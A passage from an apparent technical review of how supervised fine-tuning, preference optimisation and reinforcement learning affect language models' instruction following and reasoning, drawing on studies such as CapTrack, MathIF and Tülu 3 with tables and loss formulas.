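SFT makes the example response more probable even if the model would have written something just as good. A model gives each possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training on a token with probability $p$ raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$, so the increase for a token with probability 0.01 is 99 times as large as for one with probability 0.99. Most of the change therefore comes from tokens that the model would rarely have written.

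Some of those tokens correct a mistake, but others differ only because someone else wrote the response. Suppose a model would start its answer to the question about pens and notebooks with "Four pens cost 12 dollars", and the example response is just "22 dollars". Both lead to the right answer, but training still pushes the model hard towards the shorter one. The same weights produce all its other responses, so thousands of examples like this can make those terse too. The model may stop writing out its working, which hurts its accuracy, or write too little when a user asks for at least 300 words.

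*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for this kind of training and describes the same problem: responses from an expert or a stronger model can differ greatly from what the student model would write, and training on them directly can degrade abilities it already had.

### Adapting a finished assistant

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, measured this damage in seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families that already followed instructions. The models have between 4 and 80 billion parameters, whereas most controlled experiments stop at 32 billion. Thede and colleagues trained each model for one pass through 60,000 examples, half of them general and half from either law or medicine, and ran 28 benchmarks before and after training. For instruction following they used IFEval and FollowBench, the latter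 of which uses a language model to judge whether a response meets its constraints.

The table gives the changes after SFT on the legal data, averaged over the models in each family. Each change is relative to the original model's score, so a model that passed 80% of prompts and then lost 13.5% would pass about 69%.

| Measure | Llama (%) | Gemma (%) | Qwen (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
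| Coverage of the key points in a reference answer | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Length of responses | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |

Reasoning also got worse in the Llama models, which lost 8.2% on a score that combines accuracy on two sets of hard problems with a language model's rating of the reasoning steps. Most of that loss came from lower accuracy on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The Gemma models lost 11.3% on tests of knowledge and basic skills, mainly in maths and code, while the Qwen models remained stable on both measures. SFT therefore weakened both instruction following and reasoning in the Llama models, rather than improving one at the expense of the other.

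The models gained little in return on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. Their scores changed by −0.7% to +9.6%, with a median gain of 1.2%. Thede and colleagues built the legal data for industrial use, so a public benchmark may not measure everything the models learned from it.

The medical results show more clearly how imitation can replace a good response with a worse one. Thede and colleagues had a language model compare each fine-tuned model's answers to patients' questions with those of its original, without revealing which was which. The fine-tuned models won only 9% to 42% of these comparisons. Yet fine-tuning more than quadrupled the smallest Gemma model's accuracy at classifying causal claims in biomedical text. The medical training examples included flashcards and classification tasks, so the models were trained to give short factual answers, and they improved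 at those while their advice got worse.

Shorter responses could also explain part of the loss in instruction following. Thede and colleagues found that simple constraints on punctuation, capital letters and language were largely unaffected. But IFEval also contains minimum lengths, and a model whose responses have shrunk by a third will probably miss more of them. A breakdown by type of constraint would show how much of the loss comes from these minimum lengths.

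The study's averages are hard to interpret for two reasons. Thede and colleagues count any systematic drift that could harm users as forgetting, so shorter answers and fewer emojis lower the average, just as lost skills do. In a controlled comparison, SFT lowered the average by 12.7% and direct preference optimisation by about 2.5%, but those figures include changes of style that some users would welcome. The study also reports relative changes, which make stronger models look more stable, because a loss of five points is 5.6% of a score of 90 but 10% of a score of 50. This could explain part of the difference between the Llama and Qwen models, as could earlier training that their developers have not disclosed.

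Larger models did not consistently forget less, so it is risky to assume that the problem disappears with scale. However, only two of the models had 70 billion parameters or more.

### Forgetting in widely used models

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 trained models with the checkpoints they started from, using about 100 sub-benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, which they contrast with the severe losses reported in many earlier experiments.

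The difference is not due to a lenient measure. An average can stay the same while a model loses some answers and gains others, so Harmon and colleagues follow each question separately. Their basic measure $F$ is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. They then subtract the losses that lucky guesses would produce:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-\bar{a}_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar{a}_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right).$$

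Here $\bar{a}_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar{a}_{\text{post}}$ are the model's accuracy before and after training, and $k$ is the number of options per question. With four options, a model that guesses will be right once for every three times it is wrong, so the fraction estimates how many answers it guessed correctly before training. Suppose 12% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right, so accuracy stayed at 70%. Guessing accounts for 0.3/3 × 0.3, or 3% of the questions, which leaves 9% forgotten, even though average accuracy did not change.

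Instruction tuning of base models caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, but it substantially improved maths. Training base models to reason caused similar forgetting and larger gains. Small amounts of reasoning training on instruction-tuned models changed little except maths scores.

These results conflict with CapTrack less than the two papers' wording suggests. Harmon and colleagues call a loss of 10% to 20% moderate, while Thede and colleagues call a relative loss of that size major. The papers also start with different kinds of models. A base model gets most of its ability to follow instructions from instruction tuning, so it has little of that ability to forget. CapTrack's models already had it, so SFT could damage it.

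More importantly for the trade-off, Harmon and colleagues did not include an instruction-following benchmark. When a program could not find the answer in a response, they also used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to extract it, so that formatting failures would not count as lost knowledge. This is sensible in a study of knowledge, but it hides some of the damage to instruction following.

Harmon and colleagues did find such damage when they read individual responses. Models trained heavily on code would answer a multiple-choice question with a number when the prompt asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. The researchers think weaker instruction following may be the main reason these models appeared to forget so much. Models trained on a broad mix of data generally forgot less than those trained on maths or code alone, but the models also differed in starting point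 and amount of data, so this does not prove that broader data reduces forgetting.

### Distilled reasoning models

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's chains of thought lowered compliance with instructions in the one before-and-after test on MathIF. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 18,000 correct solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Accuracy on ordinary maths benchmarks rose in three of the four. The share of MathIF prompts on which the model met every constraint fell in all four, most sharply in the general 7-billion-parameter model, from 16.0% to 7.9%.

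The other three models met the constraint on only six to nine fewer prompts out of 420, and had started at 10% or below. All four finished at about 8%, which may be close to the rate at which responses meet a constraint by accident. The experiment is therefore good evidence of harm in one model but weak evidence of harm in the others.

Fu and colleagues also suggest that distilled models lose more accuracy than models trained with reinforcement learning when a prompt contains constraints. Their main examples are six models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on outputs of its R1 reasoning model. These lost 19% to 40% of their accuracy, while QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, lost 3%. But the full results do not divide clearly between the two methods.

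| Model | Reasoning training | Met all constraints (%) | Correct without constraints (%) | Correct with constraints (%) | Relative loss (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 17.1 | 52.9 | 31.7 | 40.1 |
| DeepScaler-1.5B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 14.5 | 58.1 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | SFT | 41.4 | 71.2 | 54.1 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT | 42.6 | 71.4 | 57.6 | 19.3 |
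| s1-32B | SFT | 21.0 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 3.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Includes reinforcement learning | 40.2 | 71.0 | 68.8 | 3.0 |

The strongest evidence for the claim is the comparison between QwQ-32B and the distilled 32-billion-parameter model. Harmon and colleagues trace both to Qwen2.5 base models. The two solved about the same share of problems without constraints and complied with constraints about equally often, yet adding constraints lowered one model's score by about 2 points and the other's by about 14. Neither the base model nor a difference in compliance can explain that gap. It could come from the training method or from the content of the training data.

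The s1-32B model is the main evidence against blaming SFT itself. It learned from a small set of reasoning examples, without reinforcement learning, and lost only 3% of its correctness. But it met every constraint on just 21% of the prompts, so it often avoided whatever difficulty the constraints would have caused. The distilled model lost far more accuracy, but it would still be both correct and compliant more often, on about 25% of prompts compared with about 13% for s1-32B. These estimates assume that correctness and compliance are independent, as they nearly were in the models that Wei and colleagues tested.

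Results for DeepScaler-1.5B suggest that the weakness can persist through a later training stage. Its developers applied reinforcement learning to the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, which raised accuracy by about five points both with and without constraints. The gap between the two therefore stayed at around 21 points, and compliance fell slightly. Assuming independence again, joint success would be about 5% for both models, so the extra training would not have helped a user who needs both accuracy and compliance.

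Further training can reduce this weakness, though. Two more models in the test, L1-Exact and L1-Max, were trained from DeepScaler-1.5B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and keeping to a requested length. They lost 20% and 18% of their correctness when constraints were added, about half of what DeepScaler-1.5B lost. Each met every constraint on 19.8% of the prompts. If meeting the constraints and answering correctly were independent, each model would do both on 8% to 9% of prompts.

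Starting from a model that already follows instructions is not enough to prevent the loss. Like s1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B started from such a model, since Meta released its parent only in an instruction-tuned version, but it still lost 24%. The amount of training may matter more. For s1.1, a later version of s1, the total change in the weights was only 0.6% of their original size. Harmon and colleagues measured 1.8% for OpenThinker-7B and just over 20% for OpenThinker3, two other reasoning models. They did not report a figure for the DeepSeek models, so this explanation remains a guess.

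### The reversal in code

MathIF covers only maths, and the claim looks different when SustainScore results from other tasks are included. Qi and colleagues tested four of the distilled models along with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. Each cell gives two percentages, the first for the ordinary model and the second for the distilled one.

| Family and size | IFEval | Maths | Multi-hop questions | Code | Overall SustainScore |
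| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 80.6 / 71.6 | 86.5 / 80.5 | 58.4 / 58.3 | 51.2 / 86.4 | 65.4 / 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 83.5 / 69.9 | 87.2 / 75.2 | 69.8 / 58.4 | 55.6 / 77.2 | 70.8 / 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 86.7 / 82.8 | 90.3 / 88.8 | 70.6 / 67.0 | 42.8 / 81.7 | 67.9 / 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 87.4 / 82.4 | 92.8 / 92.2 | 76.4 / 62.4 | 55.9 / 92.1 | 75.0 / 82.3 |

In maths, the distilled models kept less of their performance than the ordinary models at 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the differences at 14 and 32 billion are so small that they could be noise. In code, the distilled models did far better at every size. The distilled model has the higher overall score in three of the four comparisons and nearly ties in the fourth, but the ordinary model would lead in all four if the score left out code.

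Qi and colleagues conclude that SFT on long chains of thought makes models more susceptible to constraints, but they compared training methods only on maths. Their reinforcement learning models include the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, which mostly ignores constraints on MathIF and so loses little accuracy when they are added.

SustainScore also does not account for how many problems a model solved originally. Multiplying it by the original accuracy gives the share of all problems that a model solved both times. In code, this share is 28% for the ordinary 14-billion-parameter model and 61% for the distilled one. In maths, the shares are 66% and 68%, so the distilled model is slightly ahead even though it lost a larger fraction of its solutions.

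The large gap in code has at least two possible explanations. Reasoning before answering might help a model keep the function name that the task requires while also meeting a keyword constraint, although QwQ-32B also reasons first and kept only 50.0% of its programming solutions. Alternatively, the distilled models may follow fewer of the constraints. A model that does not put the required word in a function name will not break the program by renaming the function. The distilled models' lower IFEval scores fit this explanation. Checking whether their programming responses meet the constraints would show whether it accounts for their advantage.

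The token limit complicates any comparison between reasoning models and others. Qi and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per response, half as many as Fu and colleagues did. Without constraints, Qwen3-32B solved only 48.1% of the programming problems, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 65.3%. This odd result suggests that some long responses may have reached the limit before they were finished. If constraints make the reasoning longer still, a response that just fitted within the limit without them would exceed it with them, and the problem would count as a failure even though the model could have solved it.

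Together, the two benchmarks support a finding about the R1-distilled family, not a general rule that SFT makes models fragile. Models in this family lose a lot of accuracy on constrained maths problems, especially when they are small. Reinforcement learning on top left this weakness in place in DeepScaler-1.5B, but a further round that also rewarded keeping to a specified length roughly halved it in the two L1 models. A model's last training method is therefore a poor guide to how it handles constraints, and developers choosing a starting model should test each candidate under them.

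### Choices when fine-tuning

Developers can use training responses with fewer tokens that are improbable under the model being trained (the student), which reduces the pressure to change unrelated behaviour. Yu and colleagues describe methods that replace expert solutions with correct ones the student wrote itself. For problems it cannot solve, the student rewrites a solution with the help of a reference answer. Another method takes several responses from a teacher model and selects the one to which the student assigns the highest probability.

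For constrained tasks, a developer could sample several responses from the student and keep those that are both correct and compliant. The base model that Wei and colleagues tested met both criteria in 9.4% of its responses to MathIF. If every prompt were equally hard, 16 samples would contain at least one usable response about 79% of the time. Prompts vary in difficulty, so the real share would be lower, and the hardest combinations of problem and constraint would tend to drop out of the training set. Those may still require a stronger teacher.

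A related approach keeps the expert responses but gives less weight to improbable tokens. TALR, one of the methods in the survey, weights each token in proportion to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the token and $\tau$ is the median loss in the batch. If $\tau$ is 1, a token with probability 0.5 gets 50 times the weight of one with probability 0.01. This protects existing behaviour but slows learning where the model most needs to change. If a model almost always uses commas, the tokens that avoid them will be improbable and get little weight. The survey also includes methods that do the reverse and train mainly on the tokens with the highest loss, so there is no settled advice on which tokens to favour.

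The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, involves a similar trade-off. Thede and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on legal data at rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Higher rates brought larger gains on legal tasks but more forgetting. No rate avoided the trade-off, and in the main experiment the Llama models lost 13.5% of their instruction-following score even at a peak rate of $10^{-6}$. A low rate is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its ability to follow instructions. It makes sense to compare several rates by how often the resulting model is both correct and compliant, because in-domain accuracy alone would favour the highest rate.

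The developer can also add examples with explicit constraints to the training data, since SFT teaches compliance only if the examples show it. Ordinary instruction data may not be enough. Half of CapTrack's training examples were general, and training only on general data from the Tulu 3 collection left instruction following slightly worse than the legal mixture did. None of these studies isolates the effect of adding examples that combine a hard problem with explicit constraints.

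Such an experiment would take fairly little work. A developer could add constraints to some of the problems already in the training set, use a program to discard responses that are wrong or non-compliant, and train one model on the rest and a second on the same problems without the constraints. The test should use types of constraint that do not appear in the training data, because otherwise an improvement might only show that the model has learned the templates.

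## Preference optimisation

Preference optimisation usually follows SFT. In the Tülu 3 pipeline, it raised both instruction-following and maths scores, and it tends to disturb a model's existing abilities less than SFT does. But it does not reliably improve instruction following, because the model learns whatever separates the better response from the worse one in each preference pair, and that difference may have little to do with the user's constraints.

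### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the reinforcement learning objective given earlier, which favours high reward and penalises distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give up to a constant:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

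The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Preference data concerns only differences in reward. The usual assumption, which also underlies the reward model behind InstructGPT, is that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the subtraction removes $Z(x)$. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and write

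$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

for how far training has changed the log-probability of a response. The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big).$$

Responses A and B both answer the question about pens and notebooks correctly, but only A avoids commas, so A is the preferred response. The log-probabilities below are invented.

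| | A (preferred) | B (rejected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | −14 | −12 |
| Model after some training | −12 | −15 |
| Change | +2 | −3 |

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so the term inside $\sigma$ is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the term after training is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is 0.47. The model first favoured B by a factor of about 7 and now favours A by a factor of about 20. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the same change would cut the loss to 0.08, so further change could reduce it only slightly. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference.

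The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability. If A's log-probability fell by 5 and B's by 10, the loss would still be 0.47, but the model would be far less likely to write A, the response it was meant to learn. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes this kind of decline to DPO lowering the rejected response's log-probability faster than it raises the preferred one's. However, the formula above pushes the two log-probabilities equally hard in opposite directions. The asymmetry appears only for the probabilities themselves, where the less probable response has the larger gradient.

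DPO can harm abilities that show up in responses similar to the rejected ones. For example, if the rejected responses solve the problem but break a constraint, training could also make good solutions less likely.

### What a pair teaches

Responses A and B both begin "Four pens cost 12 dollars", so those tokens cancel out of the loss. The next token is "and" in A and a comma in B. The model learns different things from other pairs drawn from the same four responses.

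| Preferred | Rejected | What separates them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: correct, no commas | B: correct, commas | Compliance |
| A: correct, no commas | C: wrong, no commas | Correctness |
| A: correct, no commas | D: wrong, commas | Both |
| B: correct, commas | C: wrong, no commas | Correctness, at the expense of compliance |

The last pair is a problem because a grader who cares most about the answer will prefer B, and training will then encourage commas when the prompt forbids them. Even the first pair is not a perfectly controlled comparison, because A has two sentences and B has one.

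When a prompt has several constraints, the preferred response often breaks some that the rejected response meets. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two responses to a prompt with six constraints. One meets the first four, and the other meets the last three. Ranking by the number of constraints met favours the first response, but training on this pair also teaches the model to break the fifth and sixth constraints. When Huang and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the preferred response was at least as good as the rejected one on every constraint in only 63% of pairs.

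To remedy this, they change the prompt by reversing each constraint that the preferred response breaks. For example, "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". The preferred response then meets all six constraints, while the other meets only one. They also build a second pair with the roles swapped, reversing the constraints that the other response had broken. Each response is therefore preferred once and rejected once, which should stop the model from learning that one of them is better in general.

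*IOPO* (2024) uses a similar idea. It takes two prompts with different constraints and a response that fits each, and trains the model to favour the two matching combinations over the two mismatched ones. Suppose response A fits a prompt that forbids commas, and response B fits a prompt that requires two. Any general advantage of A, such as clearer working, counts equally for the matching and mismatched combinations, so they differ only in how well the responses fit the constraints.

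Huang and colleagues tested their method on SysBench, which places constraints in a system prompt that applies to a whole conversation, and on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three-turn conversations. They also used GSM8K to test maths and HumanEval to test code. The table gives percentages for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Model | SysBench, all constraints met | Multi-IF | GSM8K | HumanEval |
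| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55.9 | 66.6 | 87.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO, ranked by constraints met | 66.7 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 67.1 |
| DPO with reversed constraints | 71.3 | 69.2 | 88.1 | 68.2 |

Ordinary DPO improved compliance on the benchmark closest to its training data but not on Multi-IF, and it lowered the maths score by three points. Training on the cleaner pairs improved compliance on both benchmarks without lowering the maths score. Training on 20,000 noisy pairs worked no better on SysBench than training on 5,000.

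The comparison has two weaknesses. The new method also adds a margin to the loss that grows with the number of constraints on which the responses differ, so the pairs may not account for all of the improvement. And the drop in maths performance did not appear at 70 billion parameters, where GSM8K scores rose slightly under both methods.

Neither method checks whether the responses solve the task. For constrained maths problems, a developer could use programs to check both the answer and the constraints, then pair correct responses that follow the constraints with correct responses that don't. This requires at least one response of each kind per prompt, so it will miss problems that the model never solves while following the constraints.

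### Length as a hidden preference

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that people and reward models tend to prefer longer responses even when the quality is the same. If the preferred responses in a dataset are usually longer, DPO will encourage longer responses, and the model will probably break more word limits.

One remedy is to divide each $\Delta(y)$ in the DPO loss by the number of tokens in the response. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared this length-normalised version with ordinary DPO and with SimPO, a related method, and only the length-normalised version beat the starting model overall. Normalising requires a larger $\beta$, because an average over tokens is much smaller than a sum. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses $\beta$ = 5 with the normalised loss for most of its models, while Huang and colleagues use 0.1 with the ordinary loss. This difference does not mean that one model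 stayed 50 times closer to its reference.

Another remedy is to penalise length directly, but this can reduce accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on scores from a learned reward model, minus a penalty for every 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence in its answers and got fewer right on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They ran each setting with four random seeds, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

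Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias from a reward can push training towards another bias that is correlated with it. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none came with enough evidence to rule this out. A developer who penalises length should therefore measure how accurate and confident the trained model's responses are, as well as how long they are.

A blanket length penalty also shortens responses when nobody has asked for brevity. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes LIFT, which adds explicit length limits to the prompts in preference data and then applies DPO. Because the prompts state the limits, the model can learn to write briefly for one prompt and at length for another. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives length control as one example of success with DPO on hand-built instruction-following pairs, but it doesn't report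 compliance figures from before and after training.

Studies that compare methods on general conciseness are harder to apply to instruction following, because a generally concise model may still exceed a 50-word limit or fall short when asked for 500 words. In one such study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) found that PPO best balanced conciseness with proactivity, while DPO and a related method, KTO, did best on factual accuracy.

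### Scores before and after DPO

Tülu 3 is an open post-training pipeline built on Llama 3.1. Pyatkin and colleagues report scores for its 8-billion-parameter model after each stage, including scores on AlpacaEval and BBH. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model rates the tested model's responses above those of a reference model, and BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Final model, after RLVR |
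| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| IFBench | 20.7 | 25.5 | 28.9 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| BBH | 69.7 | 68.7 | 69.0 |

DPO raised instruction following and maths by about eight points each, and lowered only BBH, by one point. Preference optimisation therefore does not always trade one ability for the other. However, the preference mixes that *Tulu 3* tested include pairs made specifically for instruction following, so the IFEval gain did not come only from learning general preferences. The scores also do not measure how often a model follows instructions and performs the task well in the same response.

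The Think models of Olmo 3 changed differently. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores before and after DPO:

| Benchmark | 7B model | 32B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 |
| IFBench | 30.0 → 28.3 | 37.0 → 34.4 |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 57.6 → 62.7 | 66.2 → 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.9 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 |

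Here DPO improved performance on difficult maths and code while instruction following got worse. The declines are small but appear on both benchmarks and at both model sizes. Repeated evaluations of one model on IFEval typically vary by about 0.9 points, so evaluation noise is unlikely to explain a fall of 3.3 points.

The pairs are a plausible explanation because they favour Qwen3-32B's responses over a much weaker model's, regardless of whether the responses follow the instructions. About 11% of the 200,000 prompts came from instruction-following sets. After SFT, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model already followed instructions almost as well as Qwen3-32B, which scored 86.5 on IFEval and 37.3 on IFBench. Qwen3-32B was well ahead on programming, scoring 90.2 on LiveCodeBench. The Olmo model could therefore learn more from the pairs about solving problems than about following constraints.

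Still, the preferred responses alone would not have produced the gains. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on Qwen3-32B's reasoning made their model worse, while contrasting the same kind of responses with poor ones made it better. Preference optimisation therefore has an advantage over imitation, because it can make use of responses that the model should not copy. But if the developer wants compliance, the preferred and rejected responses must differ in compliance too.

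### Less drift than SFT

CapTrack, which measured how SFT on legal and medical data changed seven finished assistants, also tested DPO. In the controlled comparison mentioned earlier, Thede and colleagues used the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size for both methods. SFT lowered the average by 12.7% in that comparison. DPO lowered it by 2.4% to 2.7%, whether or not these factors were matched.

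In the Llama models, SFT on legal data reduced the reasoning score by 8.2%, while DPO reduced it by 1.2%. Applying DPO after SFT cut the loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7% and raised coverage of the key points in a reference answer from 14.1% below the original model to 4.8% above it.

The choice of reference model may explain part of this recovery. Thede and colleagues describe using the original assistant as the fixed reference, whereas many pipelines use the model produced by SFT. If the team also used the original assistant as the reference in the runs that followed SFT, the loss compared the damaged model with the undamaged one and could have moved it back towards its original behaviour. A developer who uses the SFT model as the reference may not see the same recovery.

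DPO did some harm. Multilingual performance fell by about 9% in some models, the Llama models became 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests, and tool use fell by 5.3% in the Qwen models. Low drift can also mean that a model has learned little. Thede and colleagues partly addressed this concern in the main experiments by choosing learning rates that gave SFT and DPO similar gains in the target field. The matched comparison used equal learning rates, so the gains may have differed.

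### DPO against GRPO on the same constraints

A developer can use a program that checks constraints either to build preference pairs or to supply a reward. Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two. They attached up to five constraints to each prompt and collected responses from five models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. In each pair, the preferred response met every constraint and the rejected response broke at least one. This left 31,751 prompts, which they used to train Tülu 3 8B with either DPO or GRPO, starting from its SFT or its DPO version.

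| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | None | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| SFT | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| DPO | None | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored 9 to 10 points higher on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, its lead was 3.4 points when training started from the SFT model and 1.3 when it started from the DPO model. With 300 prompts, differences of that size could be noise. The experiment therefore shows that GRPO is much better at teaching the types of constraint the model is trained on, but not that it generalises better to new ones.

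This comparison of DPO and GRPO also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because DPO learned from responses that other models wrote, while GRPO learned from the model's own attempts. The two responses in a DPO pair could come from different models, and so differ in style as well as compliance. This may be why the SFT model reached only 76.9 on IFEval after DPO on these strict pairs, but 81.1 after DPO on Tülu 3's own, broader preference data. A fairer test would use pairs built from the model's own responses and refreshed during training.

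Fully compliant responses were hard to collect. The best of the five models met every constraint on only 26% of the prompts, and the smallest on 6%. Of the fully compliant responses, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and 2% to prompts with five, so preference data built this way will contain few examples of the hardest combinations of constraints. GRPO can still learn from those prompts if its reward gives partial credit or if the model occasionally succeeds.

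*STAIF* (2026) uses preference optimisation for constraints that need judgement, such as tone, and then RLVR for constraints that a program can check, on the grounds that preference pairs give too weak a signal for checkable constraints. The IFEval results support this division. But Pyatkin and colleagues report only instruction-following scores for these four trained models, so the comparison does not show which method better preserves the ability to solve problems.

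### Reinforcement learning from a learned reward model

Preference data can also train a reward model that scores new responses during reinforcement learning. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this improves reasoning as well as conversation. They used PPO in every run to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a program that checked answers to maths problems or from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer.

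| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on the chat prompts improved maths almost as much as training on maths problems with a correctness reward, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. It improved conversation, as measured by AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, far more than the maths training did. The maths training scored slightly higher on the hardest maths, with 14.3% against 11.7% on AIME problems. Results for an 8-billion-parameter base model were broadly similar, except that the chat training scored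 higher on AIME.

Part of the gain probably comes from a base model learning to answer questions at all. After one pass through the maths prompts, the model trained with the correctness reward scored only 7.3% on HumanEval, which Yin and colleagues attribute largely to the format of its responses. Gains were much smaller in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already had post-training. Chat training raised its MATH500 score from 43.6% to 47.2% and its HumanEval score from 54.9% to 56.7%. Gains in other models that have already had post-training are likely to be closer to these.

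The study provides only indirect evidence about whether models follow stated constraints, because it includes no benchmark that tests this. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure the overall quality of a response, so a good answer that exceeds a word limit could still win. Chat training also made responses longer, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval, compared with 434 to 440 after training with a reward computed by a program. The improvement in conversation remained after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, but this adjustment does not shorten the responses for a user who sets a word limit.

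Pyatkin and colleagues tested this more directly by adding a reward model's score to a constraint reward. The resulting model scored 86.1 on IFEval and 31.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 92.2 and 21.3 for a model trained on the constraint reward alone. Adding the reward model's score preserved most of the general quality that constraint training would otherwise have removed, but it reduced compliance somewhat.

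## Reinforcement learning rewarded for correct answers

Developers usually train models to reason through hard problems by rewarding correct answers. In three controlled studies, this training raised maths accuracy in all six base models tested, and compliance with instructions clearly fell in only one model. Fu and colleagues attribute the loss of compliance to longer reasoning, but the evidence for that is mixed, and reasoning makes some constraints easier to satisfy.

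### What the reward leaves out

A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether a response follows the user's constraints, but training on it can still lower compliance if responses that break those constraints are correct more often, as the pens and notebooks example showed.

The formula from which DPO starts gives an idea of how large this effect can be. It multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so all right answers gain by the same factor. If the KL penalty is very weak, the trained model gives only right answers, in their original proportions. Suppose a share $f$ of the original responses complied, and that a share $a_c$ of the compliant responses and $a_n$ of the others were right. After training, the share that complies is

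$$f' = \frac{f\,a_c}{f\,a_c + (1-f)\,a_n}.$$

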